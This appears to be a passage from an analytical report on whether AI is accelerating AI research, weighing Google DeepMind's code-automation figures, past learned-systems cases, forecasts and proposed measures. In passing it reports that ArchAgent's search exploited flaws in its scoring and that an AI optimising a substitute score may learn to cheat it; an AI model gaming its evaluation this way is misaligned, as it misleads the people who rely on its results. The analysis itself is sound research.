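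The News International reports that the share of the company's code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. According to an essay by the Chinese outlet 无限研究所, the company counts a change as fully autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and 11.9% of changes met that standard.

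A doubling in five months is too fast for slow adoption to explain why progress stayed on trend. Amdahl's law is a better explanation. Suppose coding took a third of the company's research time and AI made it three times as fast. Research as a whole would be 1.29 times as fast, which might be hard to see in a noisy index. The effect could also be delayed, since code written in September mostly helps models that come out later.

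In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

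This remark and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI may do a great deal of useful work that keeps the lab on its existing trend while each further improvement takes more effort. The report also came out before three of the four models, so the situation may have changed. Without new measurements, the report deserves more weight than the interview, because it compares capability with a past trend and the interview offers no comparable figure. But the report also has an incentive problem, because the company did the measuring itself and a finding of significant acceleration could have triggered stricter safety measures.

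### Does the record of narrow methods predict what general agents will do?

Most of the methods in the nine cases learned or searched for one thing, such as a cache rule or the positions of macros on a chip. General coding agents can read documentation, write code, run tools and move between tasks, so a forecaster has to decide whether the old record is useful for predicting what they will do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research, describes the same split. Some observers take the growing use of AI at leading companies as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing tools.

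One reason to trust the record is that a more capable AI system faces the same physical and practical limits. Even a perfect designer has limited room to improve B-trees and sorting routines, and automated searches still need a reliable way to score designs. Huxiu notes that even intermediate feedback on a chip design can take days. A more capable agent may also be better at exploiting flaws in the scoring, which ArchAgent's search did.

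The record of learned methods may understate how much infrastructure AI will redesign. Some earlier methods failed because they saved too little. Others worked in a prototype, but nobody wanted to spend years fitting them into a production system, retraining them and handling rare cases. AI agents could greatly reduce that work. They also don't have to use learned methods. An agent asked for a faster index could write a B-tree with SIMD instructions, the kind of index that beat the learned indexes in the 2025 tests. AI could therefore redesign a lot of infrastructure while learned components remain rare.

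Matrix multiplication offers evidence for both sides. Extrapolating from the small improvements by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve would not have predicted the 9/4 exponent, so the record was a poor guide to what a more capable system could discover. It remained a good guide to what reaches production, because that result has not made any practical program faster.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed his forecast in large part because of progress in mathematics. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

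The inference from mathematics to AI research is open to challenge. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with certainty, but 无限研究所 argues that no such check exists for a new model design, and that an AI optimising a substitute score may learn to cheat it. Testing a new training method properly can mean training a large model, and the method that works best at small scale is sometimes not the best at large scale. Ricursive, for example, rejected one promising change because it stopped helping at 4 billion parameters. But many parts of computing infrastructure are closer to mathematics, so Patel's comparison should hold there if it holds anywhere. A program can prove that two adders are equivalent, for example, or time a kernel in seconds.

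The record of past cases is probably a better guide to the size of gains in mature components than to how many components AI will change or how quickly. Recent agents have already exceeded that record in the number and speed of changes. ECO's accepted code changes at Google far outnumber the learned components in all nine cases combined.

### What would settle the question

Changes since 2025 already give a few measures to watch:

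| | Change since 2025 | Would suggest that the old pattern continues | Would suggest that general agents are different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | AlphaEvolve cut the work on a kernel from weeks or months to days | Searches get shorter, but AI capability stays on trend | Capability grows faster than extra computing and staff can explain |
| Scope | Language models have moved from editing single functions to designing small processors | Gains stay inside components that people choose | An agent redesigns a whole subsystem and a company runs it in production |
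| Human involvement | AI did most of the work on 91% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but people steered about 88% | The 88% hardly falls | The 88% falls sharply and the share of changes that engineers must undo does not rise |

The first column shows rapid progress, but none of it is decisive. The small processors, for example, have not replaced anything. A level 3 replacement, in which an agent's design replaces a whole production database engine or chip, would be much stronger evidence. So would repeated gains of 10% or more on entire workloads, measured by outsiders against well-tuned baselines.

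Counting AI-written code is a poor way to measure research automation, since Google DeepMind's share of such code more than doubled without a measurable change in its overall progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmark scores may not reflect automation in real research either. They propose several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if companies bought more chips for the same number of researchers, so it is only useful alongside a measure of what the researchers do.

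Google DeepMind has set two risk thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it, and neither had been reached as of October. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027. A crossing would be strong evidence for the forecasters who expect acceleration. The lack of a report would be weaker evidence against them, because Google decides how to test its models and what to report.
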